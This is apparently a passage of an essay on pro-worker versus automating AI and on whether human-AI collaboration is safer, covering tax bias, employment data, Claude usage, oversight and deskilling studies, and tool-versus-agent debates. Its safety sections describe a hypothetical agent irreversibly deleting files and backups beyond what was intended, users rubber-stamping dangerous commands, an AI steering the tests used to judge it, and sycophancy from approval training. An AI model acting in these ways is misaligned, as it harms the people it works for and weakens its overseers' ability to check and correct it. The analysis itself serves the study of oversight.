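| Expertise-levelling | A clip-on oximeter lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a blood test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for those already doing the job | Ambiguous |
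| New-task-creating | Fibre-optic networks need specialist installers | Rises | Yes |

A better tool can leave a worker worse off. Suppose an electrician installs 100 metres of cable a day at $5 a metre, bringing in $500. A new tool doubles the output to 200 metres, but every other electrician buys one too, and competition cuts the price to $2. The electrician now brings in $400. Customers gain, but whether electricians also gain depends on how much more cable people want installed at the lower price.

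New tasks avoid this problem because they create demand for expertise that few people have yet. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But much of the new work since 1980 has been in professional, technical and managerial jobs, so it has done little for people without degrees who lost factory and office work to machines.

By this standard, an AI can be an excellent collaborator without being clearly pro-worker. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson imagine an assistant that discusses faults with aircraft mechanics, recommends tests and helps them learn. It would let all mechanics do harder repairs, but it would also let beginners compete with veterans for work that once required years of experience. Only a later version that trained mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workforce, would be unambiguously pro-worker.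 The economic case for pro-worker AI therefore supports some collaborative systems much more strongly than others.

### Why a profitable choice can be a wasteful one

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think companies invest too little in pro-worker AI. One reason is that some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, usually because a profitable product depends on what they know. Replacing these workers lets the company keep the extra pay, which economists call a rent, even if the replacement is less efficient.

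Suppose a worker produces $100 of value an hour, earns $60 and could produce and earn $40 in another job. The company keeps $40. An AI system would produce only $95 of value an hour but cost $45, so the company switches to it and keeps $50. The company gains $10 an hour and the worker loses $20, leaving them $10 worse off in total. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks with high rents, where workers earn well above what they could earn elsewhere.

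Developers have their own reasons to favour automation. The leading AI companies have built their businesses around selling it, and start-ups design products that those companies might buy. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also blame a belief among AI researchers that artificial general intelligence is the field's highest goal.

They admit that there is no authoritative estimate of how AI investment is split between automation and pro-worker tools. They also accept that pro-worker AI may be less profitable, in which case companies would be right to avoid it unless its wider benefits made up the difference. Their main reply is that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless, whereas a collaborator can be useful despite making mistakes. That argument has weakened since they published it in February 2026, because the best AI agent now completes about two-fifths of the Remote Labor Index's freelance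 projects acceptably, and a company can check the finished work and keep only what is good enough.

### The tax argument

Taxes can make a firm choose a machine that costs more than a worker. Suppose a job costs 100 before tax if a worker does it and 105 if a machine does. The government taxes labour at 15 per cent and the machine at 5 per cent (both rates are illustrative). The firm then compares:

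- Worker: 100 × 1.15 = 115
- Machine: 105 × 1.05 = 110.25

The firm saves 4.75 by choosing the machine, but the government collects 5.25 in tax instead of 15, a loss of 9.75. Together they are 5 worse off, which is the machine's extra cost before tax. At these tax rates, the firm would prefer any machine that cost less than about 109.5 before tax.

The real gap appears to be wider. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. The rate on software and equipment was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reforms. About half of this fall came from more generous allowances for depreciation, the value equipment loses as it ages. These rates can't simply replace the ones in the example, because the capital rate applies to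 the return on a machine after depreciation rather than to its full cost.

The paper then models how firms assign each task to people or machines, and estimates that the best tax rates are about 18 per cent for labour and 27 per cent for capital. Labour should bear the lower tax because other problems in the job market already keep employment too low. Moving from the tax system of the 2010s to these rates would raise employment by about 4 per cent and reduce the range of automated tasks by about the same proportion. But the overall benefit would equal only a 0.38 per cent rise in consumption, because firms tend to automate too much where the machine is barely cheaper than the worker, so society loses little on each task.

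Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that this reasoning overlooks the other useful things people can do once a machine takes over a task, as when supermarket staff no longer have to run a checkout. In the model, workers can move to other tasks, but a machine that is only slightly cheaper still saves too little to make up for the jobs lost. A more serious uncertainty is how much a higher tax on capital would discourage saving. If it did so more than the model assumes, the best tax rate would be lower.

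The estimates are also older than today's AI and cover all software and equipment. A company that rents AI from a provider benefits from lower taxes on data centres only if the provider passes on the saving. Later changes to tax law may have widened or narrowed the gap.

### What governments could do

Of the nine policies Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson propose, equalising the taxes on labour and capital is the most closely tied to a measured bias. Stricter antitrust enforcement would help developers whose business does not depend on automation to compete. New legal rights over expertise would help workers like the insurer's claims handlers, who might otherwise train their own replacement unpaid.

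Other proposals use the government's power as a customer and funder. Public insurance covers 43 per cent of US health spending, and public money covers 92 per cent of school spending. Governments could therefore buy AI that supports nurses and teachers, and fund research into tools that improve people's decisions without stopping them from learning. They could also loosen licensing rules so that a nurse practitioner with a good AI tool could do some of a doctor's work. Looser rules would help newcomers at the expense of some established experts, so this policy is only ambiguously pro-worker.

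### Can anyone tell in advance?

The economist Joshua Gans, in a 2026 blog post, *WTF is pro-worker AI*, objects to the definition itself. Expertise commands high pay because it is scarce. A tool that gives more people the same ability makes it less scarce, so expanding workers' capabilities can lower the value of expertise. Gans also points out that education is expertise-levelling. Reading was once a rare and valuable skill, and universal schooling made it ordinary, but nobody concludes that schooling is bad for workers.

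This is a fair criticism of the label, though Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call levelling technology ambiguous rather than harmful. Education also affects bargaining power differently from many AI tools, because people who learn to read keep the skill when they change jobs, while a technician who relies on an employer's AI may lose the ability on leaving. A tool that taught its users as it helped them would be closer to education in this respect.

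Gans, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb had already answered Brynjolfsson in *The Turing Transformation* (2023). They argue that automating one person's task can widen opportunity for others. If most people can't do a job because they lack one skill, a machine that supplies that skill lets them do the job and makes their other skills more useful. The effect on inequality then depends more on whose tasks a machine takes over than on whether it automates anything.

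Ride-hailing apps are a good test because they automated drivers' knowledge of routes. According to Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, average earnings for US taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67 per cent of the average for all workers in 2000 to 55 per cent in 2018. Over the same period, the number of drivers grew by about 60 per cent according to the paper's text, but from 289,000 to 780,000 according to its notes. On either figure, drivers' combined earnings grew faster than average earnings for all workers. The apps hurt many existing drivers but helped people who preferred driving to their other options. Driverless taxis may now take the work away from both groups, so later automation can remove opportunities that earlier automation created.

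Gans argues more broadly that nobody can reliably predict these effects. An AI that helps teachers tailor lessons might make good teachers more valuable, or it might let less qualified people do the job. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson have the same difficulty. They praise Empowerment Companion, an assistant that shows cleaners how to do a task and uses a camera to check the result, and criticise Amazon Flex, an app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology and differ in the employer's intentions, and they admit that they can't forecast which approach will prevail.

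Governments can still correct a known bias without predicting what each technology will do. If they taxed labour and capital more equally, firms would decide task by task whether to automate, and many would continue to do so. Gans would also start by asking what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution from fossil fuels. He complains that most of the nine policies lack such a justification. His complaint seems right about building AI expertise in government, but less so about tax reform.

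The objection about prediction is much stronger against policies that require officials to pick technologies. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo consider a tax on automation that would apply only to machines doing tasks better suited to people. Officials would have to know which tasks those were, and the list would change as AI improved. Grants and government purchases also involve choosing, but a health service could try several tools on a small scale and measure the effects on pay, hiring and skills before buying one for everybody.

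### How people and businesses use Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index gives some idea of whether people use Claude more for automation or for augmentation. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmentation if the user learns from Claude, develops work with it over several drafts or has it check something. The boundary is blurred, since asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual counts as automation even though it involves a second draft.

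The Index measures chat separately from use through the API, the connection that lets companies and developers build Claude into their own software.

| Month of data | Chat: augmentation | Chat: automation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | not measured |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | still the majority |
| February 2026 | 53% | not stated | down sharply |

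The chat figures up to November come from Anthropic's January 2026 edition, and the 77 per cent figure comes from its September 2025 edition. The trade publication PPC Land reported the 53 per cent figure. In March 2026, Anthropic described a fall in API automation but gave no number for it in the main text. It added that API users were still far more likely to hand over whole tasks.

The difference between chat and API use is consistent with companies having stronger reasons to automate than individuals do. But it could also arise simply because companies use the API for repetitive tasks that suit automation, such as answering billing questions. Automating a task is also different from automating a job, since a lawyer who has Claude translate a letter may spend the time saved on a client.

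The latest edition, which Anthropic published in June 2026, gives no overall split, but it suggests that a product's design affects how people use it. A typical chat that produced a blog post or article involved 13 exchanges between the user and Claude, while a typical session that produced a blog post in the coding tool Claude Code contained one human prompt. People gave Claude more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared, and on average they did so even when the same model did the work. Some of them may have chosen Claude Code because they already wanted to delegate.

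In the same edition's survey of about 9,700 users, those who automated most were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and job security, and the most likely to say that it had made their skills more valuable. The respondents were regular Claude users who chose to take part, so their answers are weak evidence about workers in general. Still, they suggest that automation can strengthen the position of workers who decide what to delegate and keep the benefit. The Turing Trap concerns workers whose employers make that decision.

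### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best employment evidence comes from US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses these records to compare occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by 19 per cent relative to the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the relative fall had been 15 per cent.

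Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose. Young workers lost ground mainly because companies hired fewer of them, not through losing existing jobs. Using an early edition of Anthropic's Index, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly used it to support their own work.

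This is consistent with substitution reducing the demand for workers and augmentation not doing so. But the researchers describe their findings as early indicators rather than proof that AI caused the change. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks once the analysis accounts for education, and it is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. However, the gap remains when the researchers exclude technology companies, and it kept growing long after interest rates, another possible cause, had peaked.

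Even if AI did cause the decline, that would not prove that companies automate too much. They might be replacing junior staff because machines would be cheaper even without the effects of taxes or rents. To find a bias, researchers would need to compare, for example, similar companies that face different taxes and see whether those with a larger tax advantage automate more.

In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude also described few layoffs but reduced hiring. They said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles. This fits Brynjolfsson's view that redesigning work is more profitable than replacing workers with machines, although satisfied customers of one AI company are a narrow sample.

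At Anthropic, junior posts have made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that human attention now limits how much the company can get from its AI agents, and that hiring managers increasingly look for judgment. AI has therefore made judgment more valuable there, but people usually acquire it by doing junior work. A company that trains beginners pays the full cost and may then lose them to a competitor, so each company has a reason to leave the training to others. AI that works very well with experienced staff could make this problem worse by further reducing companies' need for beginners.

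## Is AI built for collaboration safer?

Working closely with people can make an AI system safer, but having a person involved is not enough. People often approve what an AI does without checking it, and they may lose the skills they need to check it properly. Research on collaboration may also lead to dangerous abilities sooner, which could leave less time to make AI safe.

### Seeing, correcting and refusing

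The basic argument is that people who share the work see more of what the system does than people who receive only the finished product, so they can correct a mistake about the goal before later steps depend on it. Because they keep doing part of the work, they also keep the knowledge to judge the system and remain in a position to say no to it.

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its data storage costs. Working alone, the agent deletes all files that nobody has opened for a year, removes them from the backups too, and reports a large saving. An engineer working with the agent would have seen the list of files first and could have pointed out that the law requires the company to keep some of them. This check protects the company only if the engineer remembers the legal rules and has the authority to stop the deletion.

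Developers accept part of this argument. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that agents with less oversight have more room to misread what users intend.

### Weston and Foerster's co-improvement

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) apply the argument to AI research, where a mistake in one system could carry over into the next. A self-improving system might write its own training data, set itself tasks, grade its own answers, and eventually redesign its own code. Under co-improvement, researchers build the first system and then work with it to choose problems, design and run experiments, and analyse failures.

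Weston and Foerster, who wrote the paper at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, want developers to target research collaboration skills directly. Models already pick up some of these skills as they improve in general, but coding improved further when developers worked on it specifically. Under their proposal, laboratories would create benchmarks for research collaboration, then develop training data and methods that raise the scores.

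Weston and Foerster claim that co-improvement would be faster than self-improvement. Past breakthroughs often combined a new method with new data. For example, the image-recognition network AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Researchers found these combinations only after many dead ends. Weston and Foerster expect people and AI to find the next breakthrough sooner by working together, because each is currently good at different things.

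The paper includes no experiment comparing the two approaches. Its claim about speed also depends on AI being unable to do the research well alone. That assumption was easier to make in December 2025 than in August 2026, when, by Anthropic's own estimate, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development.

The safety argument is that researchers could steer the work at every stage and follow how the system reached its results. They would be more likely to notice a badly specified goal, such as an instruction to "solve AI" that takes no account of human needs. Weston and Foerster also expect capable AI partners to help fix AI's own faults. For example, jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules) works partly because models don't recognise the trick. A system with superhuman skill in machine-learning theory might help people build AI that is provably safe.

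Weston and Foerster expect success to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself, just as the rival approach would. With collaboration, though, people would have had more opportunities to guide its development and would have learned more along the way. Weston and Foerster also want people to remain a necessary part of all decision-making, but they predict that AI will eventually far surpass people on every measure of task performance. They do not explain why people would still be necessary after that.

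### How much human involvement is worth paying for?

Zou and colleagues, who want human-agent systems to come before autonomous ones, treat human involvement as a quantity to optimise. They define the utility of a system as:

U = V × S − C_h − C_e

V is the value of a successful task, S is the success rate, C_h is the cost of people's time, and C_e is the cost of errors, including harm to society. The best level of human involvement maximizes U.

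Suppose a successful task is worth $1,000 and a person's help costs $150 per task. With invented success rates, the average utility per task would be:

| Success rate alone | Success rate with a person | Cost of each failure | Utility alone | Utility with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | $1,500 | $500 | $600 |
| 95% | 97% | $1,500 | $875 | $775 |
| 95% | 97% | $10,000 | $450 | $520 |

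Zou and colleagues concede that the best level of human involvement will fall as AI improves, and it does fall here when the agent's success rate working alone rises from 80 to 95 per cent. But if each failure costs $10,000, the person is worth paying for even with the better agent. Collaboration therefore remains worthwhile longest where mistakes do the most harm. A company may still leave the person out if it pays only $1,500 of that $10,000 and the public bears the rest, because doing so saves the company $100 per task.

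*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* argues that the answer is unlikely to change as AI improves. It grades agents by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At successively higher levels, it chooses between paths that developers wrote, selects tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code. Below that level, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, prevent it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create security breaches that developers did not foresee.

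The paper reviews products, industry surveys and news reports, and sorts the possible benefits and harms under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy, including how much an agent can help, but the paper finds no clear benefit in full autonomy. It doesn't estimate how likely the harms are, so it cannot show that they outweigh the benefits in any particular use. It is also unclear which systems the ban would cover. A coding agent that writes and runs a short script matches the paper's description of the highest level of autonomy, but meets its definition only if the agent goes beyond constraints set in advance. If the description decides, the ban would cover tools programmers already use every day.

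The paper's main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of irreversible decisions. But those people caught the mistake because they had another source of information, not because they were collaborating with the faulty system.

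Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, define full autonomy differently, as an AI's ability to develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They reject any time limit on their opposition to it because they think some of their reasons will always apply. Like the ban on fully autonomous agents, their position would still allow a great deal of automation.

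### What happens when nobody needs people's work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that could arise even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people's work. A government funded by taxes on wages needs a productive population, and a ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs them to obey. The paper compares a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to its citizens.

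People could lose this influence through a series of choices that each seem sensible. A company that closely supervised its AI would fall behind competitors that did not. Workers would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make them easier to replace. As companies earned more from AI, they could spend more lobbying against rules that protected human work. Kulveit and colleagues think that mandatory human oversight could help, but probably only temporarily. The more such a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't.

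This supports AI that makes people's work more valuable, but gives little support to keeping people involved in name only. In one of the paper's scenarios, politicians still make the decisions but rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Such a politician collaborates with AI but has lost most of their influence. If AI does better without people, competition will also push people out of collaborative work unless rules or customers' preferences keep them there.

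*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stopped while people still had something to contribute, they might keep much of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people across most kinds of work, though not on a sudden leap in AI.

### Approving is not the same as checking

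The first step of the safety argument assumes that people who are present pay attention. Coding agents are a good test of this because many ask the user's permission before they act. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code when its default setting required approval for each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

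Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching for problems. This is plausible, since users most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical context. But users interrupt only when they notice something, so the data don't show how many problems they missed.

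Oversight was also less common on harder work. Among actions by agents built by Anthropic's customers, people appeared to be involved in 87 per cent on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. A long task has too many steps for anyone to approve each one, but the model can help by asking for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help a person oversee more work without checking every step, but only for problems that the model detects.

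Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. They caught about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The danger was visible to anyone who read the request, so this is a simple form of overreliance.

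The testers were not working on their own projects and risked nothing, so programmers might be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was announcing that an automated check would replace these requests by default. However, the result is consistent with its figures from ordinary use, where users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably safe, but people who approve nearly every request can easily approve the next one out of habit.

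The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed. Plans are easier to judge than technical commands, and there are far fewer of them to read. People therefore seem much more willing to correct the direction of the work than to inspect every action. This supports the second step of the safety argument better than the first, though many of the rejected plans may have been harmless but not what the user wanted.

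### Losing the skills to check

Even an attentive person can't catch a mistake they no longer know how to recognise. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews Budzyń and colleagues' study of four Polish medical centres that began using AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. The centres still did some examinations without AI, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided performance in the three months before and after AI's introduction.

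The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 unaided examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 unaided examinations, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

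The study cannot establish that AI caused the decline. The patients in the two periods differed, and the researchers adjusted for some differences, but others may remain. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas per examination fell too, but not significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI.

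Doctors may still find more adenomas with AI than they did without it. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without. A hospital could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill in return, but the loss matters for safety because the doctor is supposed to be the safeguard when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

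People who are still learning may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant that could write complete solutions on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01). According to PPC Land, the averages were 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The AI group was not significantly faster, although all of its members finished the second task and four of the 26 people without AI did not. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had encountered more errors and had to fix them. Finding errors is also the skill people would most need to supervise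 an AI programmer.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six patterns:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
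| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who used the AI to understand the work scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. But the groups are tiny and the participants chose their own methods, so the high scorers may have done well because they were more interested in learning. Frequent interaction also does not guarantee learning, since the four people in the third pattern exchanged many messages with the AI and had the lowest average score.

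Both studies compare working with AI to working without it, whereas the safety argument compares collaborative AI to autonomous AI. A doctor who never examined patients would presumably lose more skill than one who examined them with AI. Shen and Tamkin similarly expect more autonomous coding tools to harm learning more, since users would not have to think about what to ask. So collaboration probably preserves skills better than automation, but not well enough for an organisation to assume that its staff can still supervise the AI. The organisation would have to test them without AI from time to time.

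### A partner has influence

Close collaboration also creates a risk that the AI will influence what people think. A partner that talks to someone all day learns what they care about, and helps decide which options they consider and which evidence they see. An agent that works alone in a restricted environment has few chances to change anyone's mind.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* lists several ways AI built for collaboration could go wrong. People may trust a humanlike system too much or become emotionally attached to it. A system that adapts to its user may reinforce the user's prejudices. If a system is usually right, people are more likely to trust it when it is wrong. Training on users' approval can add to the problem by rewarding sycophancy.

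The risk is especially relevant to co-improvement because Weston and Foerster want people and AI to develop safety methods together, along with the values and written principles that AI should follow. A subtly flawed AI could influence the standards by which its partners would later judge it, even without deliberately deceiving anyone. For example, it might keep proposing tests that it happened to pass, and researchers who found its other suggestions useful might stop looking for different tests.

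Researchers can reduce this risk by having some people design tests without the system's help, or by using an unrelated AI to criticise its proposals. Kulveit and colleagues also call for testing how well AI can influence people emotionally, and for monitoring how deployed systems influence their users. These precautions give people information that the system does not control, which addresses the problem illustrated by the 1980 false alarm. They also make collaboration slower and more expensive.

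### Does collaboration research speed up the danger?

If co-improvement is as fast as Weston and Foerster hope, it could shorten the time available for safety work. The effect depends on how much it speeds up each kind of research. Let C be the amount of capability research still needed to build a dangerous system, c the amount completed each year, and s the amount of safety research completed each year. The safety research finished before the danger arrives is then:

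s × (C / c)

Suppose C is 100 units, c is 10 and s is 6, and that adequate safeguards require 80 units of safety research.

| Effect of co-improvement | Years until the danger arrives | Safety research finished (80 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 60 |
| Doubles the speed of both | 5 | 60 |
| Doubles capability research, speeds up safety research by half | 5 | 45 |
| Doubles capability research, triples safety research | 5 | 90 |

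If co-improvement doubles the speed of both safety and capability research, the same amount of safety research will be finished by the time AI reaches a given level of capability. But there will be half as much time for everything that AI cannot easily accelerate, such as passing laws or running a two-year study of what happens to doctors' skills. Co-improvement would therefore have to help safety research considerably more than capability research to make up for the lost time.

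The main reply is that pursuing collaboration changes which abilities advance first. A laboratory that followed Weston and Foerster would work on explaining results, spotting flawed experiments and understanding what researchers want before it tried to remove researchers from the process. Those abilities would make each new system easier to supervise. A laboratory that pursued self-improvement might build equally capable systems without training them to explain themselves.

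The abilities an AI needs for collaboration may not be very separate from those it needs to work alone. Safety is one of about a dozen areas that Weston and Foerster list, and most of the others, such as inventing methods and designing experiments, would be just as useful to a system working alone. Records of researchers correcting an AI could also teach a later model to work without researchers. A laboratory could limit this by focusing on skills that mainly help people check the work, but it would then give up some of the promised speed.

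Whether co-improvement is safer depends largely on what laboratories would do without it. If they would build self-improving systems just as quickly, co-improvement adds supervision without reducing the time available for safety research. If they would move more slowly, perhaps under an agreement to limit the pace of AI, co-improvement could leave too little time for that research. This is a problem for Weston and Foerster, because competing laboratories are more likely to adopt co-improvement if it is fast, but its speed also makes it risky.

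Collaboration would be safer overall only if people caught the mistakes that matter most and kept enough skill to recognise them. They would also need information that does not come from their AI partner, and their work with it would have to improve safety faster than it added danger. Sceptics would be right if people mostly approved whatever the AI proposed, or if automated checks and strict limits on access controlled unattended agents better than people could. To do so, the checks would have to work in situations their designers did not foresee, including when the agent and the AI checking it make the same mistake.

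Autonomy is a design choice, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues, so developers can set it differently for different decisions. They could leave routine commands to an automated check and still require a person to agree to the plan, the stage at which Claude Code's users push back most. Anthropic's experiment tested only single commands, so whether those users would recognise a dangerous plan is unknown.

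## What is left of the case when people slow the AI down?

As AI gets faster and more accurate, waiting for a person slows the work more and the person has less to add. A company that keeps people involved may then lose business to one that doesn't, and have to remove them too. This is the most serious objection to prioritizing collaboration, because it could happen even if everyone preferred to work with AI rather than be replaced by it. Some reasons for keeping people involved still hold, but several of them have little to do with getting better results.

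Suppose a consumer survey needs 10 hours of work from an AI and 2 hours from an analyst, and the two can't work at the same time.

| AI's speed | Time with the analyst | Time without the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 12 hours | 10 hours |
| 10 times faster | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| 100 times faster | 2.1 hours | 6 minutes |

At first the analyst adds a fifth to the time the job takes, but in the last row the job takes 21 times as long with the analyst as without. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes a fraction f of the original time and never gets faster, the whole job can become at most 1/f times as fast. The analyst's work takes a sixth of the original time, so the job can become at most six times as fast.

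The analyst also limits the firm to four surveys per eight-hour day, however fast the AI is. If the analyst needed only ten minutes per survey, the limit would be 48. The objection is therefore strongest against collaboration that needs a person at every step, and weaker where a few minutes of someone's time make a large difference.

### The argument over tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" as a way to get the benefits of powerful AI while leaving the decisions to people. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Most software keeps calculating and acting separate, so Karnofsky thought that even very advanced AI could work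 as a tool, and that people should expect it to.

Tool AI doesn't have to be collaborative, since a driver may just follow a navigation app's directions. But the case for it depends on the same hope as the case for collaboration, that a person can decide whether to act on the AI's calculations without losing much.

Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that the loss from keeping a person involved would be large. If a person accounts for half the delay in a firm's share trades, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the firm's speed, and fully automated rivals will trade first. Customers also tend to want results rather than advice, such as a car that drives them somewhere rather than excellent directions.

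Branwen also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which examples to learn from, how long to spend on a problem and which experiment to try next. It can also do anything a tool can by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting does not help.

The economic argument has held up better. Language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting existing text, which is closer to how Karnofsky imagined a tool. But developers have since trained them to act, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of AI, says this is because it makes business sense and users want it.

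The distinction between tools and agents is also less clear than the Google Maps example suggests. In *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, an online discussion of Karnofsky's proposal, one participant suggests that a tool should choose its answer separately from how it presents it. A system that words its advice to produce a particular reaction acts on the world through its reader. By that standard, a chatbot that has learned to flatter people for their approval is already partly an agent.

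Branwen's evidence that human overseers do harm is uneven. Human error causes most airline accidents, but accident records leave out the crashes that pilots prevented. Chess is a better example. By Branwen's account, from around 2007 mixed teams increasingly lost because the human made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. People remained useful only for preparing opening moves before the game, when their slowness didn't matter.

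*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, adds a historical argument. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, building human knowledge into systems helped at first, but methods that made good use of more computing power eventually did much better. Computing gets cheaper every year and human expertise does not, so systems that depend on expertise fall behind.

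A person who works alongside an AI is also a source of expertise that doesn't get cheaper. But Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is about how to build AI systems, not how to use them, and a method that relies on computing power could still produce a good partner. The essay counts against hand-written rules for when a model should ask a question. Letting the model learn this from millions of conversations is consistent with the essay, although what the model learns will be only as good as the real or simulated people in those conversations.

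### Who steered the discoveries of 2026?

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his account of working with Claude. Alpöge suggested combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and guided the search to a similar situation in the full problem. Claude increasingly led from then on and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline covers six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

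People disagree about how much the guidance mattered. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof alone and that a brilliant mathematician drove the process. The mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) is less sure. *Initial Thoughts on RH* first compares Alpöge to someone who finds a book in an infinite library and takes it off the shelf, then concedes that the comparison wrongly suggests a lack of agency. Persiflage does not know how much of the success came from skill with AI and how much from access to better models and more computing power.

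Nobody outside Anthropic can separate these, because nobody has reported how the same model did on the same problem without Alpöge. In the notation used earlier, the proof gives a value of T, but there is no matching value of A. Marcus may be right that the guidance was essential, but the fact that guidance was given doesn't show that it was needed.

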